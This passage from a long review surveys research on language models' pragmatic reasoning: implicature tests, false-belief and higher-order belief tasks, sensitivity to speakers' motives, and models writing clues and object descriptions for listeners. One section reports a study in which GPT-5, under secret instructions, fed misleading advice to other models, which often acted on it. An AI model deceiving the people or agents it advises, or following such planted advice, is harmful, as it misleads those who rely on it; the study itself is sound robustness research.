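On the constructed dialogues, the best models scored about 10 points below people, with GPT-5.4 highest at 81%. On the telephone conversations, people scored 78%, and Llama 3.3 scored highest among the largest models of each family, at 60%. Some small models did better, including the 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 3, which matched people at 78%, and Gemma 3, which scored 70%.

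The smallest models probably didn't score highest on the telephone conversations because they understood them best. The right answer in the recognition test is always "true", so a model inclined to say "true" will do well whether or not it understands anything. Gemma accepted 92% of the telephone statements without seeing any conversation. Llama 3.3 also did slightly better without the conversations than with them, so its 60% is poor evidence that it was interpreting what the speakers said. GPT-5.4 scored lower than Llama, but its score rose from 20% without the conversations to 44% with them. These differences suggest that GPT-5.4 made more use of what it read, though they are only approximate because the researchers had to reword the question for the control.

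The results for "some" are the most striking. Llama 3.3 and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 accepted all 46 statements without being shown the remarks meant to imply them. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues suggest that models may have memorised the inference from "some" to "not all". The models may also have accepted certain statements because they are plausible on their own. For example, one is that some, but not all, places tax people heavily, which is very likely true whatever anybody said on the telephone. In either case, a perfect score on these items does not show that a model has considered why the speaker said "some".

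The real gap between people and models may be smaller than the table suggests, because human responses were scored differently. The researchers counted an implicature as recognised if its average rating was higher than the participants' own usual rating. Half of the items each person saw included the cancelling remark, which lowered that usual rating. A middling rating from a person could therefore count as recognition, while a model had to favour "true".

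### Changing one's mind

Models did worse when they had to recognise an implicature and then respond to its cancellation. People succeeded at both on 90% of the constructed dialogues and 72% of the telephone conversations. The best of the larger models overall, Qwen 3 with 32 billion parameters and reasoning on, succeeded on 76% and 40%.

Cancellation scores can mislead on their own, because any fall in probability counts as a pass. The smallest Qwen 3 model, with its reasoning mode off, passed the cancellation test on 74% of the newspaper passages, even though it recognised no implicatures of any type and so had no inference to withdraw.

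The same rule probably makes GPT-5.4 look worse than it is. OpenAI doesn't release the probabilities the researchers needed, so they asked each question ten times and counted the answers. If GPT-5.4 answered "false" all ten times before the cancelling remark, the remark couldn't lower its score. When the researchers replaced the cancelling remarks in the telephone conversations with explicit denials, GPT-5.4 passed on only half of them, but that may be close to the highest score it could get, because it had already rejected 56% of these implicatures.

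Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues also tried follow-up remarks that supported the implicature and remarks unrelated to it. On the telephone conversations, GPT-5.4 kept its original answer 96% of the time after an irrelevant remark, but moved in the right direction only about a third of the time after a relevant one. They conclude that models are better at keeping beliefs than at changing them. This may be right, but the scoring again puts the models at a disadvantage, because a model that has already answered "true" all ten times cannot answer it more often after a supporting remark.

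### The same question in different situations

A model can rely less on fixed associations between words and meanings when a test keeps the words the same but changes the right answer. *DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) does this with questions that people ask for reasons other than wanting an answer. If a stern father asks his daughter "Have you done your homework?" while she is gaming, he is ordering her to stop playing. The same question from a panicked student to her classmates implies that she hasn't done hers. The model reads the question with one of these situations and chooses among five comments that the speaker might be implying. The wrong options are the question's literal meaning or things it would imply in other situations.

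GPT-4o wrote the situations and the comment each was meant to imply. Human readers chose among the options, and Arai and Ren kept the 819 items on which at least four out of five readers agreed. The readers' choice became the correct answer, even where it differed from GPT-4o's. On the 400 hardest items, people averaged 88%. OpenAI's o3 scored highest of the twelve models at 67%, while GPT-4o and GPT-5 both scored 62%.

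Arai and Ren conclude that models can write plausible situations but often fail to recover what a speaker implies in them. The results support a weaker claim. The hard items were hard partly because the researchers favoured items on which models' answers or GPT-4o's intended answer had differed from people's answers. On the full set, GPT-4o scored about 82%.

GPT-4o was also less successful at writing situations than the conclusion suggests. Readers chose the comment it had intended only 27% of the time on the hard items, and 81% of the time in a more ordinary sample. Its task was similar to Barb's, because it had to write a scene that would lead readers to a particular inference, and it sometimes misjudged them. When 16 people wrote situations from the same instructions, readers rated theirs as more likely to lead to the intended comment, but more often found GPT-4o's more original.

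These models often erred by reading too much into a remark, whereas the 2022 models had erred by taking remarks literally. In one item, an older sibling confidently asks a younger one, who is struggling with heavy groceries, whether to carry some of them. People took this as an offer of help, but a model interpreted it as "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." In another item, a parent who had ignored a child's request for louder music asks, looking sheepish, for the volume to be turned down. People took this as a request to lower the volume, but a model interpreted it as an apology for not considering the child's love of music.

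Both readings are possible, and a more suspicious reader might prefer the first. The models seem to have trouble judging how much weight to give a detail such as "confidently" or "sheepish". When a model is the speaker, this kind of error could matter more than an overly literal reading, since a model that overestimates what listeners will infer may leave too much unsaid.

Arai and Ren tried to correct the errors with instructions. In the most effective prompt, they told the model to consider the literal question, then the evidence in the situation, and finally what the speaker wanted. This prompt helped raise the smallest GPT-5 model's score from 41% to as much as 73% on the full set, but did little or nothing for larger models.

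### Writing the reasoning into a program

In Grice's account, a listener considers what else the speaker could have said. In *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation*, Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026) wrote this reasoning into programs that use a language model for specific steps. They compared these programs with the same model answering in a single pass.

One program interprets roundabout phrasing. If someone says that Black Bart "caused the sheriff to die", listeners tend to infer that something about the death was unusual, because a speaker would normally say "killed" for an ordinary shooting. The program gives the language model a typical and an unusual version of events and asks how a speaker would normally describe each. It rules out any version whose normal description is simpler than what the speaker said, on the grounds that the speaker would have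 used the simpler words. It then chooses the most likely version that remains.

With GPT-3.5 filling in the steps, the program chose the unusual version about 80% of the time across 15 stories, while GPT-3.5 almost never chose it when asked directly. But when the speaker simply said "killed", GPT-3.5 was almost always right by itself, and the program was right only about 80% of the time.

A second program covers a wider range of implicatures. When someone asks Betsy how Alex did in a talent show and she replies that Alex sang a song, she suggests that the performance was dull. The program checks her reply against a list of rules based on Grice's maxims and picks the rule she most plausibly broke. The language model then proposes four interpretations based on that violation, and the program selects the answer option that fits most of them.

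This was more accurate overall than a single pass. It helped GPT-3.5 and a small Llama model, but GPT-4o did about as well without it. The maxims contributed little to the improvement, most of which remained when the researchers deleted them or replaced them with irrelevant checks, such as whether the reply was a natural reaction to being threatened with a fork. The improvement probably came from proposing several interpretations before choosing one.

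Like RSA calculations attached from outside, these programs do the reasoning for the model, but their success suggests what was missing. GPT-3.5 could generate the usual description of a killing but didn't use that knowledge when someone described one in an unusual way. GPT-4o's scores are compatible with two explanations: it may already do something equivalent in a single pass, or it may reach the same answers another way.

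### When people disagree

All these tests need a right answer, but some remarks may not have one. Lombardi and Lenci (2026) object in *Conversational Implicatures through the Lens of LLMs* that many studies assume a single correct interpretation, although people's interpretations vary a good deal. In one telephone conversation in ImplicatureX, for example, a speaker says, "We're close to the golf course," and the test treats this as implying that the family golfs near home. A listener could just as reasonably take it as a description of the neighbourhood.

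How much people agree on what a remark implies depends on the kind of remark. Kang (2026), in *Understanding Conversational Implicatures in Humans and LLMs*, gave 20 people a choice of two interpretations for each of 36 remarks. They chose the expected one 99.2% of the time for sarcasm, but only 79.2% of the time for roundabout descriptions of causes, such as calling intruders "the reason behind the passing of the victims". The sample is small, but about a fifth of the answers for these descriptions were unexpected, and some of the people who gave them may simply have read the sentence differently.

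Arai and Ren dealt with this by discarding disputed items. This answers the objection for their scores, because a remark's ambiguity does not explain why a model misses a reading that four in five people share. Tsvilodub and colleagues kept the disagreement and measured how well each system predicted the full distribution of people's answers. Their second program predicted it better than a single pass did, though again only with the weaker models.

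The variation in how listeners interpret a sentence matters a great deal to a speaker. Suppose a school tells parents that "some students passed", and seven in ten take this to mean that others failed. The school would mislead those parents if every student had passed, and it would fail to inform the other three in ten if it was relying on the hint to deliver bad news. A model that always picks "not all" would score 100% against the majority answer, but that score cannot show whether the model can estimate how many parents would interpret the sentence each way.

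### The speaker's meaning and the listener's belief

Hu and colleagues offered two possible explanations for the models' success. The models might have no theory of mind and rely on patterns in the wording, or they might have acquired a rough theory of mind in training, because tracking what people believe and want makes it easier to predict what they write. The experiments could not distinguish between these explanations, and the researchers had not designed the questions to require theory of mind.

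A few of their questions touch on what a listener will believe. In one, Henry switches off the television and picks up a textbook just before his mother comes in, then tells her he has been reading. To make sense of this, a reader has to see that Henry expects her to believe him. The correct answer, though, is only that he doesn't want to get into trouble for not studying, and a model could choose it by knowing how such stories usually go.

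More often the model has all the information the listener has, so it can use its own interpretation to predict the listener's. Speakers can't always do that, because a listener may have missed part of the conversation. Suppose Bo hears that Cai wanted someone to buy drinks, then leaves the room before Aya adds that Cai must have bought them by now. A model that has read the whole conversation should conclude that nobody needs to buy drinks, but it should also expect Bo to come back with some. ImplicatureX tests only for the first conclusion, and Aya would need the second to know that she should message Bo.

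## Tests of reasoning about beliefs and motives

Psychologists have long used false-belief stories to test whether children can keep track of a character's outdated belief, and researchers now give language models similar stories. Researchers have since also asked models what one person thinks another person thinks, and tested whether models trust a speaker who stands to gain from being believed.

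### False beliefs and what people can see

In one classic story, a bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate". Sam has never seen the bag before, cannot see inside it, and reads the label. She will believe the bag holds chocolate, so a respondent who knows about the popcorn has to set that knowledge aside. In another story, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box. When John comes back, he will look for it in the basket.

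Two common tests of theory of mind ask what Sam believes is in a closed bag wrongly labeled "chocolate", and where someone who was away when Mark moved a cat out of a basket thinks the cat is. GPT-3.5 answered both correctly with near certainty, and Michal Kosinski argued from results like these that theory of mind may have emerged in language models. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, then changed small details that should change the answer. GPT-3.5 still gave "chocolate" a probability of 95% when the bag was transparent, 98% when Sam could not read, and 87% when Sam had filled the bag and written the label herself. When Ullman asked where Mark thinks the cat is, the model gave the basket 99%, although Mark had moved the cat himself.

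Ullman argued that failures like these should outweigh a high average score. A machine that knows 5 × 5 is 25 but cannot multiply 213 by 261 has probably memorised answers. That is a fair judgement of GPT-3.5, but the errors may not all come from reasoning about beliefs. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports work by Pi and colleagues in which many of the errors disappeared when the story spelled out what the change implied. A model that doesn't register that Sam can see the popcorn will get her belief wrong even if it reasons well about beliefs.

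Newer models still have some trouble reasoning about what people have seen. In *CogToM*, Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026) turned 46 psychological tasks into 8,513 multiple-choice questions and gave them to 22 models, which had to answer with a single letter. The best, including GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, scored above 80% overall. GPT-5.1 scored 96% on questions about hidden emotions but only 62% on questions about how seeing something affects what a person knows, which children usually understand before they understand hidden emotions. It might have done better if allowed to write out its reasoning.

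Two of the CogToM tasks resemble what a speaker has to do. In one, a character is writing letters about the same thing to people who know different amounts about it, and the model chooses which of four descriptions to use. The models averaged over 70% on this task. It resembles audience design, except that the model doesn't write the descriptions itself. Tong and colleagues suspect that models may recognise the style of an explanation without working out what the reader knows. For example, a description that defines every term looks like one for a beginner, regardless of who will receive the letter.

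The other task gives a character limited information about a quantity and asks what the character would estimate. Knowledge also mattered in the example of Gina's "Some athletes smoke", where what Fred could infer depended on how much she knew. Tong and colleagues used a language model to expand most of their tasks from examples, but for this task three batches in a row failed their review. The model wrote usable stories but could not supply suitable numbers for the answer options, so an expert set them by hand. This is only anecdotal, but it fits GPT-4o's difficulty in writing situations that led readers to the inference it intended.

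### Beliefs about beliefs

Suppose Aya thinks Bo left the room before hearing that the drinks are taken care of, and doesn't know that Cai texted Bo the news. Does Aya think that Bo thinks somebody still has to buy drinks? Yes, and Aya will therefore send Bo a message that Bo doesn't need. A respondent who reports the facts, or what Bo actually believes, will wrongly answer no, because nobody has to buy drinks and Bo knows it.

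This is a second-order question, because it puts one person's belief inside another's. A speaker needs only first-order reasoning to predict what a listener will conclude, such as that the parent will think some students failed. She needs second-order reasoning to anticipate the listener's view of her. The tutor, for instance, has to consider that the parent may think she wants to sell resit lessons. An onlooker describing the same situation needs third-order reasoning about what the tutor thinks the parent thinks the tutor wants. The second and third orders therefore matter most for pragmatics.

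In *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, Street, Siy and colleagues (2024) wrote seven short stories with true-or-false statements about what the characters thought and felt. They collected more than 29,000 responses from people, each to a single statement. GPT-4 got 89% right and people 90%. The human figure is the share of statements that the majority answered correctly, which is a demanding benchmark because a majority is usually right more often than an individual.

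But the scores didn't fall steadily as the statements became more deeply nested. GPT-4 did better at the deepest level than two levels earlier, and people were almost perfect at the second-deepest level. Street and colleagues suggested that people may switch to a different mental process for deep nesting, and that GPT-4 may have learned the pattern from human text.

An audit by You, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief Nesting*, suggests a simpler explanation, that the deeper statements may not have required much deeper reasoning. For each layer of a question, they identify the event in the story that settles it. The number of different events is the question's effective order. In the drinks example, Aya's own belief depends on the news about Cai, while her belief about Bo's belief depends on what Bo heard before leaving, so the effective order is two. If Bo had stayed in the room,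 the same remark would have settled both layers, and a respondent could have answered without distinguishing Aya's view from Bo's.

The table shows Street and colleagues' results alongside the audit. They count the respondent's own mental state as the first level, so their level 3 is what other researchers call second-order.

| Level | GPT-4 | Flan-PaLM | People | Average effective order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
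| 2 | 100% | 100% | 96% | 1.00 |
| 3 | 95% | 95% | 93% | 1.07 |
| 4 | 73% | 79% | 82% | 1.50 |
| 5 | 82% | 77% | 98% | 1.50 |
| 6 | 93% | 71% | 82% | 2.00 |

Even the deepest statements drew on only two separate events on average. Some listed several mental states side by side without nesting them. Among the true statements with at least three layers, nearly half described a belief that the story had stated outright. You and colleagues annotated these stories with a language model, so the figures are approximate, but they found the same problem in tests they could check by program. In Hi-ToM, a widely used benchmark, only 2.5% of the fourth-order questions needed a separate event for each layer. In 85% of the fourth-order questions, the right answer was also the answer to a shallower question or the object's true location.

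### Does nesting measure recursion?

You et al. then wrote their own stories, in which every layer depends on a different event. The models had to answer in their own words, without extended reasoning. Twenty people also answered questions about three of the stories.

| Respondent | 1st order | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0% | 62.0% | 58.5% | 32.5% | 36.0% |
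| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5% | 33.0% | 42.5% | 16.0% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5% | 34.5% | 41.0% | 17.0% | 16.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0% | 49.0% | 32.5% | 14.5% | 14.0% |
| People | 58.3% | 31.7% | 58.3% | 6.7% | 11.7% |

These scores are far below those of 2024, but they understate what the models can do. With extended reasoning, the four models averaged 60.5% at the fourth order and 57.9% at the fifth. Claude Opus 5.5's score on the written stories also rose from 35% to 89% when it could choose from seven options, while GPT-6 Sol's barely changed. The options may have given Claude clues, as You and colleagues suggest, but such a large jump makes it hard to treat the lower score as the limit of what it can track. The human scores are not a fair benchmark either, because the participants could not reread the stories.

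You et al. found that when two smaller models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, answered fourth-order questions incorrectly, 75% and 50% of their wrong answers, respectively, were correct answers to a lower-order question. A model that made this mistake as a speaker might plan for what the parent believes about the exam but overlook what the parent believes about the tutor.

Even these stricter questions may not require recursion, meaning the simulation of one mind inside another. You and colleagues also built a system in which the language model only records who witnessed each event and who knew that they had, and an ordinary program answers the questions. To find what Aya thinks Bo thinks, the program looks for the latest event that Aya believes Bo knows about and takes the answer from it. It could do the same for five people in a single search. With this help, the models averaged 70% at the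 fourth order and 81% at the fifth, again without extended reasoning. When the researchers supplied correct records for a sample of 90 questions, the program answered all of them correctly.

This suggests that much of the difficulty is keeping accurate records of who knows what. It also means that a high score would not show how a model reached its answers, and You and colleagues acknowledge that effective order doesn't establish the minimum computation a question requires. A speaker may need only good records to predict what a listener believes about a cake or a cat. Motives are harder to predict because often no single event settles what somebody wants.

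### Opponents who adapt

In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used an inspection game to test second-order reasoning. An employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. The model played the employee for 150 rounds against a program that anticipated how the employee's expectations would change. To do well, the employee has to consider how each choice will affect what the employer expects next, much as a speaker might consider what a remark will reveal about her.

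GPT-5 earned an average of 26.6 points a round, about as much as the human participants. GPT-4.1 averaged only 18.5, but this rose to 27.8 when it was prompted to predict the employer's move before choosing its own. The same instruction raised DeepSeek's average from 18.0 to 25.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 14.2 to 22.4.

The instruction may simply have prompted GPT-4.1 to use predictions it could already make, since its predictions of its opponent were better than chance. But DeepSeek and Gemini also earned more, even though DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance and Gemini's were worse than chance. Across the groups, players who changed their choice more often tended to earn more, so the instruction may have helped partly by making the models less predictable.

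In a second game, a version of rock-paper-scissors, the opponents reasoned to three different depths. GPT-5 adjusted its own depth to match them and outperformed the human participants. This is good evidence that at least one model can adapt to an opponent who is tracking it, although the players did not exchange words.

### Listening to someone with a motive

The parent who knows about the resit lessons is wary of what the tutor says, and psychologists call this kind of caution vigilance. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, compared models with a mathematical account of an ideally vigilant listener. In this account, the speaker values each action the listener might take according to

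R(a) = λ × R_L(a) + (1 − λ) × R_S(a)

where R_L is what the listener gains from action a, R_S is what the speaker gains, and λ is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 (purely selfish) to 1 (purely altruistic). As in the tutor example, the speaker plans for a literal listener, and the vigilant listener works backwards, here from a recommendation to how good the product probably is. But this speaker cares about what the listener does, and the listener may be unsure how selfish the speaker is.

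Wu and colleagues first checked whether models distinguish advice from information that nobody meant to share. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimated the difference between the numbers of blue and yellow dots in a picture, then saw another player's estimate. Like people, the models shifted their estimates less towards the other player's when it was offered as advice than when they observed it secretly. Writing out a chain of thought made the models shift further, usually more than 60% of the way to the other player's estimate, while people shifted about a third of the way.

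The researchers then had people recommend products in finance, real estate and medicine, varying how close each person was to the listener and how large a reward they received. They correlated each model's opinion of the products with the ideal listener's, with 1 being a perfect match. GPT-4o reached 0.91, and three other large models scored between 0.79 and 0.88. The reasoning models did worse, with o1 at 0.71 and DeepSeek-R1 at only 0.33. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.79 when it was the listener, but slightly below zero when it was advising a user who had received the recommendation.

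The best models score high, but they may not be reasoning as the suspicious parent does. In the Stick Contest, a weak argument could backfire because a judge thought about what else the contestant could have shown. Wu and colleagues varied who was speaking and what that person stood to gain, but not what else the person might have said. A model could therefore also score well by simply giving less weight to what people say when they are paid more.

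The calculation also takes each model's own ratings of the speakers' trustworthiness as given, so a model that overrates everyone's trustworthiness could still score highly. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) found this kind of bias when it compared how people and models, including four Claude models, rated the motives behind someone's behaviour.

The models' vigilance largely disappeared when Wu and colleagues tested them on 300 real sponsored segments from YouTube videos, with the brand names removed. No model's correlation exceeded 0.19, and several were about zero. A reminder to consider the speaker's intentions and incentives raised the best result to 0.31. The fit was also worse for longer segments, which suggests that the sales talk distracted the models from the speaker's motives. Part of the drop may have occurred because every speaker was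 sponsored. Their motives therefore probably varied less than in the invented scenarios, and a narrower range tends to lower a correlation.

A later study, *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026), tested both how models evaluate bad advice and how they act on it. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, did three kinds of task: finding a safe download among dangerous websites, choosing the best online listing while avoiding a scam, and picking the code change that fixes a security flaw. GPT-5, which knew the right answers, sent them suggestions under secret instructions either to help or to mislead.

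Without advice, the models succeeded about 71% of the time. Helpful advice raised this to 91%, and malicious advice cut it to about 31%. Yet the models could usually tell that advice was bad when asked. On a scale from −1 (harmful to the goal) to 1 (ideal), they rated malicious suggestions −0.47 on average and helpful ones 0.54. There were only 24 tasks, so the exact percentages mean little, but all six models were better at judging advice than at acting on that judgment.

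A warning that the advice might be manipulative recovered about 18 percentage points on average, but almost none on the coding tasks. It also made the models worse at using good advice. The parent in the theory had an advantage over these models, having already known about the resit lessons. Without the warning, the models could only have inferred the adviser's motive from the suggestions.

### Judging other people's words

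In nearly all of these tests, the model is an observer or a listener. It reports what Bo believes or decides how far to trust a salesman, but its phrasing doesn't affect what anyone believes. In the inspection game, the model is a participant but doesn't have to say anything. Robinson and colleagues found a gap between judging and acting, so a model that can recognize a misleading remark may still make one. To test whether a model's understanding of listeners affects its choice of words, researchers need to have the model write something and then see what a reader concludes from it.

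## Tests of choosing words for a listener

Speakers are harder to score than listeners because a speaker usually has many acceptable things to say. An experimenter can compare a model's words with the best choice according to a theory, or give the words to a person and see how that person interprets them. The first method takes less effort, and some early work on language models as speakers relied on it.

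Jian and Siddharth (2024), in *Are LLMs good pragmatic speakers?*, compared Llama 3 8B, a small open model, with an RSA speaker. Each of their 2,940 reference games had seven pieces of furniture that differed in size, colour, type and direction. For each game, the researchers listed possible descriptions of the target and recorded the probability Llama assigned to each. They then calculated the probabilities an RSA speaker would assign, with a penalty for length. The correlation between the two sets of probabilities was only about 0.3. Llama tended to give higher probabilities to full descriptions, such as "a large, grey chair facing forwards", than to shorter ones that left out details the listener didn't need.

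Llama and the RSA speaker agreed better on the order of the descriptions, with a rank correlation of up to 0.74. But many of the candidate descriptions were of other furniture in the set, so a model could get much of that agreement just by ranking true descriptions above false ones.

Jian and Siddharth found no clear evidence that Llama was a good pragmatic speaker, but their results are not strong evidence against it. People also depart from the basic RSA model, for example when they say "the small blue pin" where "the small pin" would do. The study also did not test whether people could find the furniture from Llama's descriptions.

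### From target to guess

*On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) used the party game Wavelength, in which a speaker sees a target number and gives a word or short phrase as a clue, and a listener guesses the number. The number lies on a scale from 0 to 100 between two opposite ideas, such as hot and cold. For a target of 70 on the hot–cold scale, people's clues included "iced coffee", "refrigerator" and "early winter". Listeners who heard "early winter" guessed 76.3 on average, about 6 points too high.

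The speaker can say almost anything, unlike in the game with the blue square, but the result is still a number. The speaker also has to be somewhat precise. A listener who heard "ice" would know that the target is towards the cold end, but would probably guess too far in that direction.

The study had 708 participants and 100 problems, made from 50 pairs of ideas with two targets each. For each problem, five participants each wrote a clue and the researchers added a sixth. Fifteen people guessed from each clue. The researchers kept the clue that led to guesses closest to the target, and another 25 people then guessed from it.

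The larger models interpreted these clues about as accurately as people did. When Qwen3 32B wrote out its reasoning first, it missed the target by 9.9 points on average, compared with 9.0 for people. Always guessing 50 would have given an average miss of about 25. The best model in each family also placed clues on the scale much as people did, with correlations above 0.9. However, the models were overconfident, typically putting most of their probability on a few numbers where people's guesses spread over a range.

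Qwen did less well at writing clues. The researchers showed its clues to people, collected five guesses for each, and measured how far the average guess fell from the target. The average miss was 15.5 points when the model answered immediately and 14.2 when it used a chain of thought, compared with 9.0 for human clues. For a target of 60 on a scale from short to long, the model immediately answered "jeans", and people guessed 84. With a chain of thought it chose "poem", and they guessed 20. They guessed 59 when given the human clue, "Hollywood movie".

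The design probably exaggerates this difference. Each human clue had apparently done better than five others in tests with real listeners, while the model's clues were first attempts. A person's first attempt would presumably miss by more than 9 points. The same selection helped the models as listeners, since they were guessing from clues that people had found easy.

### Consulting a listener before speaking

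The researchers then added a simulated listener to help the speaker choose its clues. Earlier programs had chosen descriptions this way, but Andreas and Klein (2016) noted in *Reasoning About Pragmatics with Neural Listeners and Speakers* that those programs needed special engineering for each domain, simplified representations of the world and specially annotated data. A language model can supply both the candidate clues and the listener.

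In the Wavelength version, the model first writes 32 candidate clues. The program then prompts a model as a listener and obtains the probability that it would guess the target from each clue. It chooses among the clues by the rule

S₁(u | s) ∝ S₀(u | s) × L₀(s | u)

Here s is the target and u is a clue. S₀(u | s) is the probability that the model would offer the clue anyway, and L₀(s | u) is the probability that the listener would guess the target from it. The program rescales the products to add up to 1 across the candidate clues, then draws a clue at random with those probabilities.

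Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model offers "jeans" 30% of the time for a target of 60 and "novella" 10% of the time. As a listener, it gives 60 a probability of 2% after "jeans" and 20% after "novella". Multiplying each word's two probabilities gives 0.006 for "jeans" and 0.02 for "novella". If these were the only candidates, the program would choose "novella" 77% of the time, although the model was originally three times as likely to say "jeans".

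The basic RSA speaker chooses words based only on what the listener will conclude and how much effort the words take. The speaker in this program also takes into account how likely the model already was to produce each clue, which discourages clues that would be odd in other ways. The rule has the same form as the one in Nguyen's account of preference training, but this program checks each clue before giving it.

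The check reduced human listeners' average error from 15.5 to 11.9 points, and from 14.2 to 11.6 when the model also used a chain of thought. On the scale from short to long, both versions chose "novella", for which people guessed 49. The improvement suggests that Qwen had more information about how listeners would respond than it used when it answered directly.

The improvement must depend on how the program chooses among the 32 clues it draws, not only on having 32 tries. If it chose using only the speaker's own probabilities, the result would be much the same as asking once.

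Extra candidates can come with worse results, as in an experiment by Tsvilodub and colleagues. GPT-3.5 had to describe a scene containing a coloured shape in a room in a way that distinguished it from one, four or eight similar scenes. In one program, GPT-3.5 wrote ten descriptions and judged which scenes each one fitted, and the program selected the description that ruled out the most alternatives. This did worse than a single request with a worked example. GPT-3.5 wrote the ten descriptions without seeing the other scenes, so all of them may have lacked the details needed to distinguish the scene. A second program added details to the best description for up to five rounds, and it beat the single request when there were four or eight other scenes.

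In the Wavelength study, increasing the number of candidates from 10 to 32 improved the clues, at least when a model did the guessing. This would be expected if the listener was good at picking. A rule that only discarded strange clues might have achieved some of the same gain, but the study did not test one. Extra thinking time is a less likely explanation, because chain of thought gave the model room to weigh several clues but improved the result by little more than a point.

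Qwen could probably judge a clue better than it could think of one. Its first attempt may still have taken the listener into account, since a speaker can consider the listener and still fail to think of the best clue. The experiment shows that a prediction about the listener can improve the model's choice of words, but not how much the model was already using such a prediction.

Adding RSA barely improved the models' guesses when they were listeners. The researchers suspect that the models were too confident for it to help, since RSA can adjust little when a model has already put nearly all of its probability on a few numbers. Supplying better or worse alternative clues made hardly any difference.

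### When a model judges the clues

Two language models also guessed from the same clues. The table gives the average distance between the guess and the target, so lower is better. All the model clues came from Qwen3 32B.

| Who guessed | Direct | Chain of thought | Direct, with listener check | Chain of thought, with listener check | Human clues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 14.4 | 12.3 | 7.7 | 6.8 | 9.9 |
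| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.2 | 12.7 | 9.9 | 8.6 | 8.5 |
| People | 15.5 | 14.2 | 11.9 | 11.6 | 9.0 |

The checked clues were better than the human ones when Qwen was the judge, but worse when people were. The check improved Qwen's direct clues by 6.7 points when Qwen judged them and by only 3.6 when people did, so about half of the apparent gain depended on having Qwen as the audience.

Some of this is expected when a program selects clues to suit a particular listener. But Llama, which neither wrote nor selected the clues, also benefited more than people did. The two models may share associations that people don't have. A speaker that uses such a model to predict its readers would become clearer to other models faster than to people.

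This matters for the study's broader finding that many models, with the listener check, matched or beat the human clues, because Qwen was the only judge of that comparison. The researchers tested models up to GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and gave people only Qwen's clues to guess from. Newer models may well write better clues, but using a model as the judge would be a poor way to test this.

Averaging guesses can also hide disagreement. If half the listeners guess 50 and the other half guess 90, the average is right for a target of 70, but every listener is 20 points off.

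### Finding an object in a picture

Describing one of several visible objects is a more ordinary task, and success is easier to define because the listener either finds the object or doesn't. Ma, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Are Not Pragmatically Competent in Referring Expression Generation*, tested models that accept images as well as text. They marked an object in each of 1,485 photographs and asked people and models to describe it so that someone else could find it. Other people then saw each photograph without the mark and clicked on the object they thought the speaker meant.

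These listeners found the object from 92% of people's spoken descriptions and 89% of their written ones. GPT-4o did best among the models, at 60%. In about six in ten of its failures, the listener thought more than one object fitted the description. GPT-4o's success rate was 83% when the picture contained only one object of its kind and 48% when there were others, while people's descriptions worked about equally well in both cases.

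In one picture with several cookies, GPT-4o described the target as a single chocolate cookie with a crackled surface on a black and white checkered cloth. People called it "the largest cookie" or "the chocolate cookie in the front". GPT-4o's description was accurate and much longer, but the listener couldn't tell from it which cookie to choose. Some of these failures may be visual, because a model has to see how the cookies differ before it can describe the difference. But recognising the object was evidently not the main problem, because GPT-4o did much better when the target was the only object of its kind in the picture.

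The models were also wordy. In GPT-4o's successful descriptions, about 90% of the words did not help identify the object, compared with less than 10% for people. Asking for brevity cut this to 53%, but the success rate also fell, from 60% to 52%. Models also seem to need such a request when they play the same game repeatedly. *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (2026) describes pairs of models that shortened their descriptions only when told to.

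Some of the longer descriptions begin with "The object in the red box", although the researchers had added the box as a mark and the listeners couldn't see it. The models may have been repeating their instructions, which mentioned the box, and the phrase did little harm because a description followed. Still, a speaker who was thinking about what the listener could see would have left it out.

Wright and Suhr (2026), in *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, tried to train these habits away. When people hear a description, their eyes move towards the object as the words narrow it down. The researchers trained one model to imitate these movements, using recordings of people listening to descriptions. They then used it as an artificial listener to train a speaker, Molmo, a 7-billion-parameter model, and rewarded individual words according to where the simulated gaze moved. For comparison,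 they trained other speakers with an ordinary model listener that pointed at an object. The table shows how several of the speakers did with human listeners.

| Speaker | Target found | Average words |
|---|---|---|
| Molmo before this training | 75.2% | 15.4 |
| Rewarded if the gaze ever reached the target | 80.0% | 9.5 |
| Rewarded for each move of the gaze towards the target | 75.5% | 4.0 |
| Rewarded only if an ordinary model listener chose correctly | 86.0% | 18.1 |
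| People | 92.5% | 3.4 |

No trained speaker matched people in both clarity and brevity. The one that worked best used more words after training because its reward did not penalize extra words. The one that used four words was no clearer than the original model, though people located its targets about three seconds sooner. It sometimes left out too much. For example, it described a bowl only as "Bottom-left", while a person had written "bowl on bottom left".

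Here too, some improvements didn't carry over to people. One speaker trained with the ordinary listener averaged 4.4 words and did well when another model had to find the objects, but human listeners found only 73.9% of its targets, slightly fewer than with the untrained Molmo. Ma and colleagues had already found that a model listener's judgments of whether a description identified its object matched people's only about two-thirds of the time. One of Wright and Suhr's wordier speakers mentioned a red box highlighting the bowl, which suggests that rewarding success alone does not reliably remove details the listener can't use.

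After training, the speaker works without the artificial listener. It may have learned to predict where people will look, or it may have learned that short phrases about position usually work, which would be an amortised habit of the kind discussed earlier. One could distinguish these possibilities by giving the speaker a listener who sees the picture differently, for example in mirror image, and checking whether it says "right" instead of "left".

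### Judging an answer and giving one

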